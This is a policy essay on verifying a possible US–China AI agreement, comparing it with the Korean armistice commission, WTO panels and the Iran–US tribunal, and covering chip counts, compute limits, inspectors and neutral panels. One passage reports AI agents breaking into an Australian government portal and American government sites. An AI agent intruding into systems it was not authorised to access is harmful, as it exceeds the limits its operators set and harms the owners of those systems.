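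### Appeals that nobody can hear

Both appeals went to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges. It should have seven and needs three to hear a case. The United States had blocked new appointments because it believed the body was exceeding its powers, so when two of the last three judges finished their terms in December 2019, only one remained.

A panel's report becomes binding only when the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic unless someone appeals, in which case it must wait until the appeal ends. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes the result as "a legal limbo" in which the loser appeals, nobody can hear the appeal, and the report never takes effect, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The loser now has roughly the veto that each side's officers had on the Military Armistice Commission in Korea, although the WTO panel has already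 published its reasons, which the Korean commission seldom managed to do.

The system worked better before 2019. In 2014 China lost a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan over its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. China dropped its export quotas the following year. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against up to $3.6 billion of American trade a year, after the United States failed to bring some anti-dumping duties into line with a ruling.

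In 2020 China joined a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, in which some WTO members send appeals to arbitrators, but the United States stayed out, so it does not cover disputes between the two. The Appellate Body still had no members in 2026. USTR's *Additional Duties on Certain Products from the United States* lists the American complaint about China's retaliation as pending.

China's behaviour after 2019 does not necessarily show that it had stopped accepting rulings. A government that complies while its rival appeals to a body that can no longer hear cases gives up its own tariffs and gets nothing in return, and the United States had made such an appeal against China in 2020. But China, like the United States, did avoid rulings this way when it could.

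### What the judges had to find out

Customs officials publish tariffs and bill importers for them, so the WTO panels did not have to uncover any secret ones. In most of the Hague cases, the claimants had contracts, bank records and title deeds. The two sides could still dispute the facts, especially the value of a company that Iran had taken over, but both could usually give the judges documents. These bodies therefore tested the judges' ability to adjudicate far more than their ability to verify.

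Case A-30 in The Hague is closer to what the inspectors in Korea had to do. Iran filed it in 1996, accusing the United States of covert operations as well as unlawful sanctions. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* notes that covert operations are difficult for Iran to prove. The tribunal can call for documents, but it cannot send inspectors to search American intelligence files. Thirty years after the filing, it had still not decided the case.

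The losing countries could also tolerate defeat. At worst, Iran had to pay a private claim, and it had covered most of that expense in advance with money it could not otherwise have recovered. It had also received billions of dollars under the same bargain. Under WTO rules, a country that loses can keep its tariff if it accepts retaliation of about equal value. These rulings did not require Iran or China to give up weapons or reveal secrets, and both countries expected to win other cases.

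The number of cases also mattered. A tribunal with thousands of claims can disappoint both governments in one case and still have something to offer them in later ones. If a panel ruled only once a decade, on whether a great power had broken its most important promise, each loss would look like a verdict on the whole relationship.

### Would either power accept a ruling on its security?

Any agreement on AI would limit something that both governments connect with military power. A sceptic could therefore accept everything above but object that paying a bill or removing a tariff is weak evidence of what either government would do when its security was at stake, and the record mostly supports this objection.

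The security exception in GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". It lists the circumstances in which this applies, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues from the words "it considers" that the decision belongs entirely to the country invoking the exception. Panels have accepted that a government has wide discretion over what is necessary, but have held that they can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists. The 2022 panel found that the steel and aluminium tariffs were not imposed during an emergency of the required kind.

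The panels' reading is better, because the list would serve little purpose if a government could invoke the exception in situations not on it. The United States rejected the ruling and, according to CSIS, consistently denies that a panel may judge a security measure at all. It responded similarly when China complained in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced computer chips, and again in 2025, when China challenged new tariffs that Washington linked to fentanyl.

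The United States has taken this line in The Hague too. In the 1981 agreement it pledged not to intervene "politically or militarily" in Iran's internal affairs, and Iran relies on that pledge in Case A-30. According to Doughty Street Chambers, the United States argues that the pledge was a "general political commitment" and gave the tribunal no legal standard for judging national security policy. The wording partly supports this, since it describes what American policy "is and from now on will be". But the agreement also lets either party submit a dispute over "any provision" to the tribunal, and it makes no exception for the pledge.

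Iran raised the issue again in February or March 2026, when it filed a claim over the American strikes on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, according to VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court*. The claim became Case A-34. Because the strikes were public, this claim should be easier to prove than the one in Case A-30, but Doughty Street Chambers thinks the tribunal is unlikely to reach it soon.

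A wider war began on 28 February 2026, and by November Iran was seeking $290 billion in damages from the United States, according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026). In June the two governments had signed a memorandum that mentioned at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Sums of this size are more likely to come from negotiations than from a tribunal that spent decades on the Shah's arms contracts.

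In 2006 China used an option in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to exclude disputes about military activities and maritime boundaries from compulsory rulings. When a tribunal found in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights across much of the South China Sea had no legal basis, China declared the award null and void. The United States refused to carry out the 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. In 2018 Iran sued the United States in the same court under a 1955 treaty between the two countries, and the United States then withdrew from the treaty.

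Some evidence points the other way. The $400 million that the United States returned in 2016 had been meant for weapons, and the tribunal has heard disputes over military equipment for decades without either government withdrawing. But these cases concern payment for arms sold long ago, and the rulings do not restrict what either army may do in the future. A government may well accept outside judges on arms payments while rejecting them on how it uses its weapons.

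Governments can also reclassify a subject as a security matter. When China defended its limits on rare earths before the WTO, it mainly argued that it was conserving a natural resource and protecting the environment, and it complied after it lost. In April 2025 it placed new export controls on several of the same metals and gave national security as a reason. By then the metals had more strategic value and relations with the United States were much worse. Under a later agreement, either power could likewise defend disputed conduct on security grounds, unless the agreement ruled out that defence.

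## What inspectors would have to check in a US–China AI agreement

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They had published no limit on what either could build, so inspectors would have had very little to check. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, which better show what inspectors would need to find out and whose secrets they would see in the process.

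### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the May meeting, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The leaders had also discussed AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

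The dialogue on AI began in September as part of the trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). They had already held one session and planned another before the end of November. The two countries also agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent had proposed the alert system on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

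China called the arrangement an AI dialogue and counted the November round as the second. The United States called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and counted November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The name could matter in a treaty because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually mean AI far more capable than people. A limit on "superintelligence" might therefore cover today's chatbots under the first definition, but no existing system under the second.

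On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. His speech, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not promise that either side would show the other its test results. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government seems to have published an account of that round by the start of December.

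The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced a broader but only spoken promise. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry wrote that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. An American complaint that China had broken the military promise would therefore have to rest on an American official's account of a conversation.

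The incident channel is closer to something that a government could break, because it could fail to send a promised warning. The other side would then have to discover the incident itself, which would sometimes be possible. AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little human involvement, have already broken into other people's computers. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions OpenAI agents that got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. If an American company's agent did this to a Chinese ministry, the ministry might detect the intrusion, but it would need the company's records to know whether the agent had acted on someone's orders.

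Neither government was moving towards inspections at the end of the year. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By 1 December they were arguing over chips again, after Washington tightened controls on Chinese companies that used American chips remotely.

### Five kinds of claim

Developers *train* an AI model by using thousands of chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. Running the finished model to answer questions is called *inference*. The same chips can do both, so an inspector visiting a busy data centre cannot tell by looking which one they are doing.

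*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that a country's declared uses of its chips are what it claims and that it has no undeclared uses. The port teams in Korea had no way to find undeclared shipments.

Governments could accuse each other of at least five kinds of violation, and the evidence for each is in different hands.

| Claim | Main evidence | Who holds it | What an inspector might learn |
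|---|---|---|---|
| A country has undeclared chips | Sales records, power use, visits | Chip makers, data centres, electricity companies | Industrial capacity and the location of military computers |
| A training run was too large | Chip logs, network traffic, power readings, saved weights | The developer and the data centre | Training methods, data and the model itself |
| Someone used a model in a forbidden way | Records of requests and orders | The developer, its customers or an army | Private data or military plans |
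| A model failed a safety test, or never took it | The model, the questions and its answers | The developer and the testers | The model's weaknesses and any dangerous knowledge it has |
| A laboratory did forbidden research | Code, notes and the memories of staff | The laboratory and its staff | Nearly everything the laboratory knows |

Chips are the easiest to check, because they are expensive physical objects and a serious training run needs thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to begin by finding the chips that already exist. The Korean armistice required no comparable inventory. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private American institute that thinks superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction. MIRI's draft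 would also track new chips from the factory and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An inventory of chips would have to be very accurate to be useful. If a country declared a million chips and inspectors could count them to within one per cent, they could miss 10,000, which is enough for a large secret training run.

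India TV's *China hits back at US over warning to American firms* reports that Chinese companies have trained models by renting time on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. An agreement would have to settle whether these chips count as China's or the host country's. Inspectors would need the host's consent to enter, and the host might not have signed the agreement, as South Korea had not signed the armistice. Inspectors would also lack American sales records for chips that China makes for itself. In November Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few Nvidia H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

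Checking how a finished model is used is much harder than counting chips. The Shenzhen promise is a good example. Suppose an army's software picks forty targets and an officer approves the whole list in ten seconds. Even if the military let an inspector see records of this, the two governments could still disagree about whether a human had been "involved". The American government has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The two governments also have not defined a "major" military operation.

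Inspectors can rely on a safety test's score only if they know that the developer tested the same model it later released, since it could have submitted a weaker one. A developer can guard against this suspicion by registering a fingerprint of the tested model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters even one of them. Inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model running in the data centre. They would still have to be sure that the computer there was reporting the correct fingerprint. Baker and colleagues hope to solve this problem, among others, with security features in the chips.

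A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs questions and answers that nobody should publish. The score may also have to stay secret, because a rival who saw a high one would know the model was worth stealing. The parties would then have to agree on what score is too high. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model scored below a limit does not prove that the limit was right.

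Secret research leaves the least physical evidence. A better training method may be a few pages of code known to five people, yet it can undo a limit on computing. If researchers find a method that needs half as many operations, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP will produce what previously took 10²⁵. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect that research. The restriction would be hard to state precisely, because much research that makes AI more capable also makes it cheaper to run, and a laboratory could honestly describe the same experiment either way.

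### A training run with assumed numbers

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that capacity the developer uses, and the length of the run in seconds. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), about 2,900 chips would reach the limit.

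With 2,000 chips the total is

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is about two-thirds of the limit. With 10,000 chips it is about 3.5 × 10²⁵, or three and a half times the limit. The larger group of chips would reach the limit in 29 days.

If the developer says it had 2,000 chips for this run and the accuser says 10,000, inspectors can count them. If both sides agree on 2,000, they may still disagree about how heavily the chips were used. This matters because 2,000 chips running at 58 per cent of capacity would reach the limit in the same 100 days. Power meters would help, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. But the share of capacity that a developer could have achieved on a given task has to be estimated, and Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research. With 10,000 chips, the uncertainty would hardly matter, because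 they would have to run below 12 per cent of capacity to stay under the limit, and few owners would leave such expensive equipment nearly idle for three months.

Now suppose both sides accept that 10,000 chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent. The developer could still offer several accounts of what they were doing:

| What the developer says | Size of the run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| All the chips trained one model | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
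| 2,000 trained a model and 8,000 answered customers' questions | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Four groups of 2,500 each trained a separate model | 8.6 × 10²⁴ each | Yes, if the limit applies to each model |
| 2,000 trained a model and 8,000 wrote practice answers for it to learn from | 6.9 × 10²⁴ or 3.5 × 10²⁵ | It depends on what counts as training |

In principle, inspectors could check whether the 8,000 chips served customers by measuring the traffic between them, because chips training one model together must constantly exchange updates, while chips answering questions can work in small groups. They could not use sensors to settle whether practice answers count as training, because that is a matter of interpretation. Developers now commonly have a model attempt many problems and then train it on its better attempts. The calculation that produces these attempts is inference, but its purpose is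 training. The armistice's "same type" rule had left inspectors with the same difficulty.

The four separate models raise both kinds of question. Inspectors would have to find out whether the developer later merged the models or used three of them to train the fourth. If it did, the parties would have to decide whether to add together the compute used in the training runs. They would face the same decision if a developer bought a model already trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trained it with another 6 × 10²⁴.

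The limit does not even settle what counts as an "operation". Many chips can do roughly twice as many calculations a second if they use less precise numbers, and developers often accept the loss of precision. A rule that counts every calculation equally would penalise them for this. Training programs also repeat some calculations to save memory, and Baker and colleagues discuss how to account for the repeats. Negotiators could settle most of these questions in an annex, but they would have to do so before either side was accused of a violation, because afterwards each side would know which answer helped it.

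Inspectors could test a developer's account by repeating some of the work. Suppose the developer of the 2,000-chip run saved a copy of the weights every hour, which gives 2,400 steps. The inspectors choose twenty steps at random, rerun each from its saved weights with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer lied about a tenth of the steps, the inspectors have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one false step. A secure cluster of 100 similar chips could rerun all twenty steps in about seventeen days.

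The method checks only the work that the developer has declared, so the inspectors must also account for every other chip in the building. They need the training data and the weights, which are the developer's most closely guarded secrets. A dishonest developer might also prepare fake code and data that pass the check. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet developed tests for such deception.

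### Who would inspect and who would judge

Under MIRI's draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the example, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until the coalition had developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of their work. They would also carry out "challenge inspections" of suspicious places, similar to those of the Korean mobile teams.

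Intelligence agencies and national police forces would do most of the searching for hidden chips, with Chinese police searching in China and American police in the United States. Police searches would work against a private company hiding chips from its own government. If the government itself was hiding them, the other side would probably learn of them only from its spies or a whistleblower.

The agreement would have an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members. Neither could outvote the other under any voting rule, so the council would begin with the same weakness as the Military Armistice Commission. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join the council if they have significant power or some particular influence over AI development. Those are sensible reasons to want a country in the coalition, but they have little to do with whether it would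 judge impartially. The draft seems to leave each rival to make the final judgment for itself, since it gives special support to independent American and Chinese efforts to check compliance.

To enforce the 16-chip rule, inspectors would have to prevent small, hidden groups of chips from working together. At the speed assumed above, sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, and about five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. Sixty such groups, hidden in sixty buildings and connected over the internet, could together reach 10²⁴ in a month if they lost no speed. Working over the internet would slow them down, perhaps a great deal. The 960 chips would cost about $30 million, which a government could easily afford.

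Baker and colleagues are more concerned with evidence than with institutions. They describe six "layers" of verification, and think that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself:

- Security features in the chips would record what the chips did.
- Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure things such as power use, and secure computers would check whether the declared work accounted for it.
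- Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Each country's intelligence services would go on collecting evidence.

Both sides would examine the taps in advance to make sure that they could detect cheating without leaking secrets. Computers could then analyse the data confidentially, so that an inspector might learn, without seeing the model, that a run had stayed within the limit. This would remove much of the reason for preferring neutral inspectors to a rival's, but each side would still have to trust the people who installed and maintained the taps.

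Only some of the layers produce evidence that outsiders could use. A neutral expert could examine a power meter or rerun part of a training run, but could do much less with an intercepted telephone call, because the government that supplied it would not want to reveal its methods. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that third parties find intelligence harder to verify. A panel of neutral states might therefore receive the strongest evidence of a hidden data centre in a form that it could not test.

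Under the six-layer scheme, states decide for themselves whether they are confident that the others are complying. Baker and colleagues note that a country's refusal to cooperate could count as a violation of procedure, and that others could presume it was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such a rule, withholding the flight log at Uiju would have been a breach in itself. But a government could abuse the rule by asking to see a rival's most sensitive military data centre, expecting a refusal, and then announcing that it had caught a violator. The rule would therefore need to limit where inspectors could demand to go, and cheaters would have good reason to work in the places inspectors couldn't demand to see.

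A simpler arrangement would place American inspectors in Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones. They would see daily work that a visitor might miss, and could informally ask engineers about an unexplained group of chips. Neither country would have to find a neutral state with enough expertise. Each government would receive reports from inspectors it had chosen, and would interpret those reports itself.

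General Ridgway worried that enemy inspectors in Korea would gather intelligence. The risk is greater with AI, because an inspector with access to a model's weights might copy the model, not just report on it. The host would therefore restrict the inspectors, and they would report the restrictions as obstruction. Both sides would probably be partly justified. China might refuse to admit American inspectors to its laboratories at all, as the northern side in Korea refused to allow American officers behind its lines, and the United States might refuse Chinese inspectors.

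Resident inspectors would also be badly placed to settle a public dispute. If the Americans in Shanghai reported an illegal training run and the Chinese government denied it, other countries would have one rival's word against the other's. Its own inspectors' report may be enough for a government deciding whether to keep complying, but a government that wants its allies to join in sanctions would need a witness the allies trusted.

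### What the proposals cannot yet do

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews for their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed. They believe states could "eventually" verify rules on large-scale AI, meaning projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that cheaters could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial progress.

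Most of what the inspectors in the example would need is still an unsolved problem. Nobody has shown how to confirm from network traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work. Engineers would have to design or identify suitable taps and sensors, build tamper-proof enclosures for the servers, and set up small clusters that both sides considered secure. The strongest verification features in chips would require new designs, and countries might have to replace chips that lacked those features.

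Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, could start much sooner because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A large training run needs many engineers, and one of them might talk. A government that gave the work to a small group of military staff and punished anyone who reported it would have a better chance of keeping it secret.

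Scher and colleagues at MIRI are more confident than Baker and colleagues. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, though they add that advances in AI could make it less effective. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because MIRI's plan is to gather the chips into monitored buildings and put inspectors next to them without waiting for better devices. MIRI's claim still depends on the coalition finding nearly all the chips and on governments admitting the inspectors, and nobody has tested either assumption.

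Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such an agreement "does not yet exist". They accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They hope that a much greater fear of superintelligence will persuade governments to accept these drawbacks. If that fear came suddenly, for example after an accident, negotiators would have to use whatever methods were ready, which on present evidence would be counting chips, reading power meters, interviewing staff and spying.

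## Would a neutral panel on AI split as the Korean commission did?

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States accused a Chinese company of using 10,000 chips to exceed the limit. The company replies that most of the chips were serving customers. The two governments could ask a panel of neutral states to investigate, if they could agree on which states were neutral. In Korea, the two sides argued for months about whether the Soviet Union was neutral. The argument could be worse over AI, because most of the countries able to judge such a case buy their chips from American companies.

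### Who could serve

The armistice counted a country as neutral if its forces had stayed out of the war. An equivalent rule for AI would admit almost every country. A more useful test would be whether a country could withstand the consequences of finding against either rival. Switzerland, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil are plausible candidates by that test, though none is an obvious choice.

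They are examples rather than nominees. Scher and colleagues deliberately take no position on which countries should join the United States and China on their proposed council. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) would rely on American and Chinese inspectors. A writer in Tech Policy Press wants "some neutral technical standards body" to set the tests for new models, a job more for engineers than for governments.

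Three of the five candidates have already joined Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. The department said the project was not meant to isolate any one country, but according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the aim is a coalition that can compete with China. Singapore was a founding signatory, and the UAE joined soon afterwards (Hudson Institute, 2026). India followed in February 2026.

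In November 2026 all three signed a further declaration with the United States, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". A panel might have to investigate chip smuggling, and China could fairly object to being judged by countries that had promised its accuser to help stop it.

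Sweden would face the same objection. It was one of the UNC's two neutrals in 1953, but it joined NATO in 2024, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica too.

| Country | Ties to the United States | Ties to China | Technical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Its national research supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips | A free-trade agreement since 2014 | Two leading technical universities, but a small pool of people |
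| Singapore | Pax Silica; American warships use its port | Its largest trading partner | An AI safety institute of its own |
| India | Pax Silica; security talks with the United States, Japan and Australia | Heavy imports, and a disputed border | Very many engineers, few with experience of the largest training runs |
| UAE | Pax Silica; needs American licences to import advanced chips | A major customer for its oil | Has trained its own models, with many foreign staff |
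| Brazil | American companies supply much of its cloud computing | Its largest export market | Good universities, little experience of the largest training runs |

All five depend mainly on American chips and cloud companies for advanced AI, and all five also trade heavily with China. The two rivals can apply pressure in different ways and at different speeds, so these ties do not make the five balanced. Washington can hold up a chip licence for the UAE in a week. In 2025 it also imposed tariffs of 39 per cent on Swiss goods, later reduced, and 50 per cent on many Brazilian goods. President Trump openly linked the Brazilian tariff to the prosecution of the country's former president. China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine in 2020, after Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China said the duties were about unfair pricing, but a country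 considering joining a panel of inquiry would probably remember the timing.

India served as the fifth member in Korea and chaired the commission in Vietnam, so it has the best record of the five. China accepted India in 1953, but the two countries fought a border war in October 1962, four months after the Vietnam commission's special report, and their soldiers killed one another on the border again in 2020. Singapore hosts many data centres and handles much of the trade in computer equipment, so it might have to judge a case about chips that had passed through its own port.

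Singapore, India and the UAE would drop out if China rejected every member of Pax Silica. The United States might then object to the members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. That would remove Brazil, and would also have removed India and the UAE if China had not already rejected them. Only Switzerland would remain.

Even Switzerland's neutrality is disputed. It copied the European Union's sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Moscow now regards it as a party to the conflict, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. On 27 September 2026 the Swiss voted on a proposal to ban military alliances and to allow sanctions on belligerents only with United Nations approval. More than 70 per cent of voters and every canton rejected it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative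 to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on economic sanctions case by case.

This is a reasonable policy for a small European country, but it gives Beijing reason to ask whether Switzerland would also copy EU sanctions on China if the EU imposed them over Taiwan. In March 2026, Switzerland and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that set up regular ministerial talks on foreign and security policy (Swiss government, *Switzerland steps up cooperation with EU on foreign and security policy*, 2026). But an impartial judge does not need to be indifferent to every war. Switzerland has also offered to host an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027 (Swiss government, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026), so it evidently wants to be involved in international discussions of AI.

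A panel needs several members, so the two governments would have to tolerate some they disliked. That makes the voting rule more important.

### What the votes could produce

Simple arithmetic shows how much a panel's composition matters. Suppose that the panel decides by majority whether a violation took place, that nominated members always back their own side, and that each independent member reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), whether the accused is guilty or innocent.

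| Members | Chance of finding a real violation | Chance of clearing an innocent party |
|---|---|---|
| Two nominees from each side | 0% | 0% |
| The same four and one independent member | 80% | 80% |
| The same four and three independent members | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| The same seven, but one of the three always clears the accused | 64% | 96% |

With two nominees on each side, every vote is a tie, so the panel can neither convict nor acquit. A fifth member would break every tie, and the panel would be right exactly as often as that member is. With three independent members, the panel is right when at least two of them are. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent, so the panel is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

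Suppose the accused has bribed or frightened one of the three members. The panel will then find a real violation only if both of the others are right, which happens 64 per cent of the time (0.8²). It will clear an innocent party unless both of the others are wrong, so it does so 96 per cent of the time. If half of all accusations are true, the panel is right in 80 per cent of cases, the same as a single honest member. The accused can therefore cancel the benefit of having three members by capturing just one. If it captures two, the panel will never find against it.

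The first row is more pessimistic than what happened in Korea, where the Swedish and Swiss members did not always back the side that had nominated them. They supported a strict reading of the aircraft rule that hurt the UNC. Even so, if the two American nominees judged honestly and the two Chinese nominees always backed China, the panel could sometimes rule against the United States but never against China. Each government would foresee this and choose loyal nominees, so a panel copied from Korea would very probably split.

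The model leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make its figures too optimistic. Members would not judge independently, because they would see the same evidence. Suppose that in one case in ten a forged computer log fools all three. Each member could still be right 80 per cent of the time overall, by doing better in the other cases, but the panel's accuracy would fall from 89.6 per cent to about 87. Three members from countries that depended on the same government's goodwill might also give the same wrong answer to keep that goodwill, whatever the logs showed.

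Accusations may also be false more often than true, particularly if governments make them for political effect. Suppose that only 20 of 100 accusations are true. The panel with three honest members would uphold about 18 of those and about 8 of the 80 false ones, so nearly a third of its findings of guilt would be wrong. If the panel instead required all three independent members to agree before finding a violation, it would uphold fewer than one of the 80 false accusations, but it would catch only about half of the real violations. Negotiators would have to choose between these errors, and the side that expected to be accused more often would want the stricter rule.

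Access matters more than either of these. If the host keeps inspectors out in half of all cases and the panel makes no finding in those cases, three honest members will catch about 45 per cent of real violations, whereas one honest member with full access would catch 80 per cent.

Finally, the model assumes that every question has a right answer. How many chips were in the building is such a question, but whether writing practice answers for an AI model counts as training it may not be, if the agreement does not say. In that case, adding members would not make the panel more accurate, though it could settle the question by vote.

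### The case for a panel and the case against it

A panel would be most useful for convincing countries outside the dispute. If Washington wanted Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling chip-making machines to the accused company, their governments might ask for stronger evidence than American intelligence reports. Other countries would also have a role in the agreement itself because, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, a real system for monitoring AI training would need the cooperation of states that host the relevant chips and cloud services. Those states would be more willing to act on a finding if countries like them had helped make it.

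A finding can be useful even if it does not convince everyone. The accused might embrace any dissent, as the Soviet Union did over Vietnam in 1962, and a country that did not want to offend the accused could use the dissent as an excuse for not accepting the finding.

A panel could also help a government back down. If the American accusation was mistaken, the president who had made it on television would find it awkward to say so, but he could announce that he accepted the panel's report. If the accusation was true, China could close the data centre on the panel's advice without admitting anything to Washington. This works only if the government wants a way out. A public finding of guilt could make retreat harder, since the leader would seem to be giving in. The panel could reduce this problem by reporting privately first and giving the accused thirty days to put things right.

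Using neutral inspectors would reduce the risk to companies' secrets but not remove it. A Swiss inspector who saw a company's training code could do less with it than an American one, because Switzerland has no rival company to give it to. But a foreign intelligence service might recruit the inspector or break into his computer. The protection also depends on what the panel passes on. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and it may not filter or withhold anything. If the same rule applied to a neutral panel, each country would soon have the inspectors' notes on the other.

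The panel would therefore need the right to keep evidence from both governments and report only its conclusions. Withholding the evidence would bring back the doubt that the inspection was supposed to remove. The central argument of *Proving the Negative* is that more assurance exposes more secrets, while limits on exposure leave uncertainty that domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand yet more assurance. A neutral panel does not remove this trade-off, but it may give both governments a somewhat better bargain, since revealing a secret to neutrals in Geneva does less harm than showing it directly to the rival.

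The most obvious objection to a neutral panel on AI is that its members would vote in blocs. Independent members can prevent this, provided that someone can appoint them even when a government wants the seats to stay empty. The Iran–United States tribunal has an outside authority that fills seats by circulating a list of names. The United States and China would have to agree on such an authority before any dispute arose. The Secretary-General of the United Nations would be a natural choice, but *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two governments disagree about the role of bodies like the United Nations in governing AI.

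The more serious objection is that a panel cannot force its way into a site when it is denied access. A rule that treated refusal as a breach would only partly answer this objection. Third countries would understand a refusal more easily than a dispute over chip logs, but they still would not know what was inside the site.

Panels are also slow. The WTO case over China's retaliatory tariffs took years, while the 10,000 chips in the example would pass the limit in 29 days, so a reasoned judgment would come too late to stop that run. However, a panel could have the power to order within a day or two that nobody delete the logs, move the chips or switch on the finished model. It could then take a few months to write its report. The order would protect the evidence even if the company had already finished training the model.

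A panel's finding of a violation might carry no penalty, as in Korea. An agreement on AI could instead let the injured side suspend a matching obligation, much as the WTO authorises retaliation over tariffs. But if both governments signed because they think very large training runs are dangerous, letting the second government carry out its own would add to the danger. Restrictions on chips or trade would be a better penalty, especially if third states joined in.

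The neutral states' lack of expertise matters only for some tasks. Any competent official can learn to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors with access to the buildings could immediately start counting chips and installing security cameras to watch for any being removed. It is much harder to read a training program and tell whether it does what the company claims. Neutral governments could hire people for this, but most people who have worked on the largest training runs learned how at American or Chinese companies, and many would hope to return.

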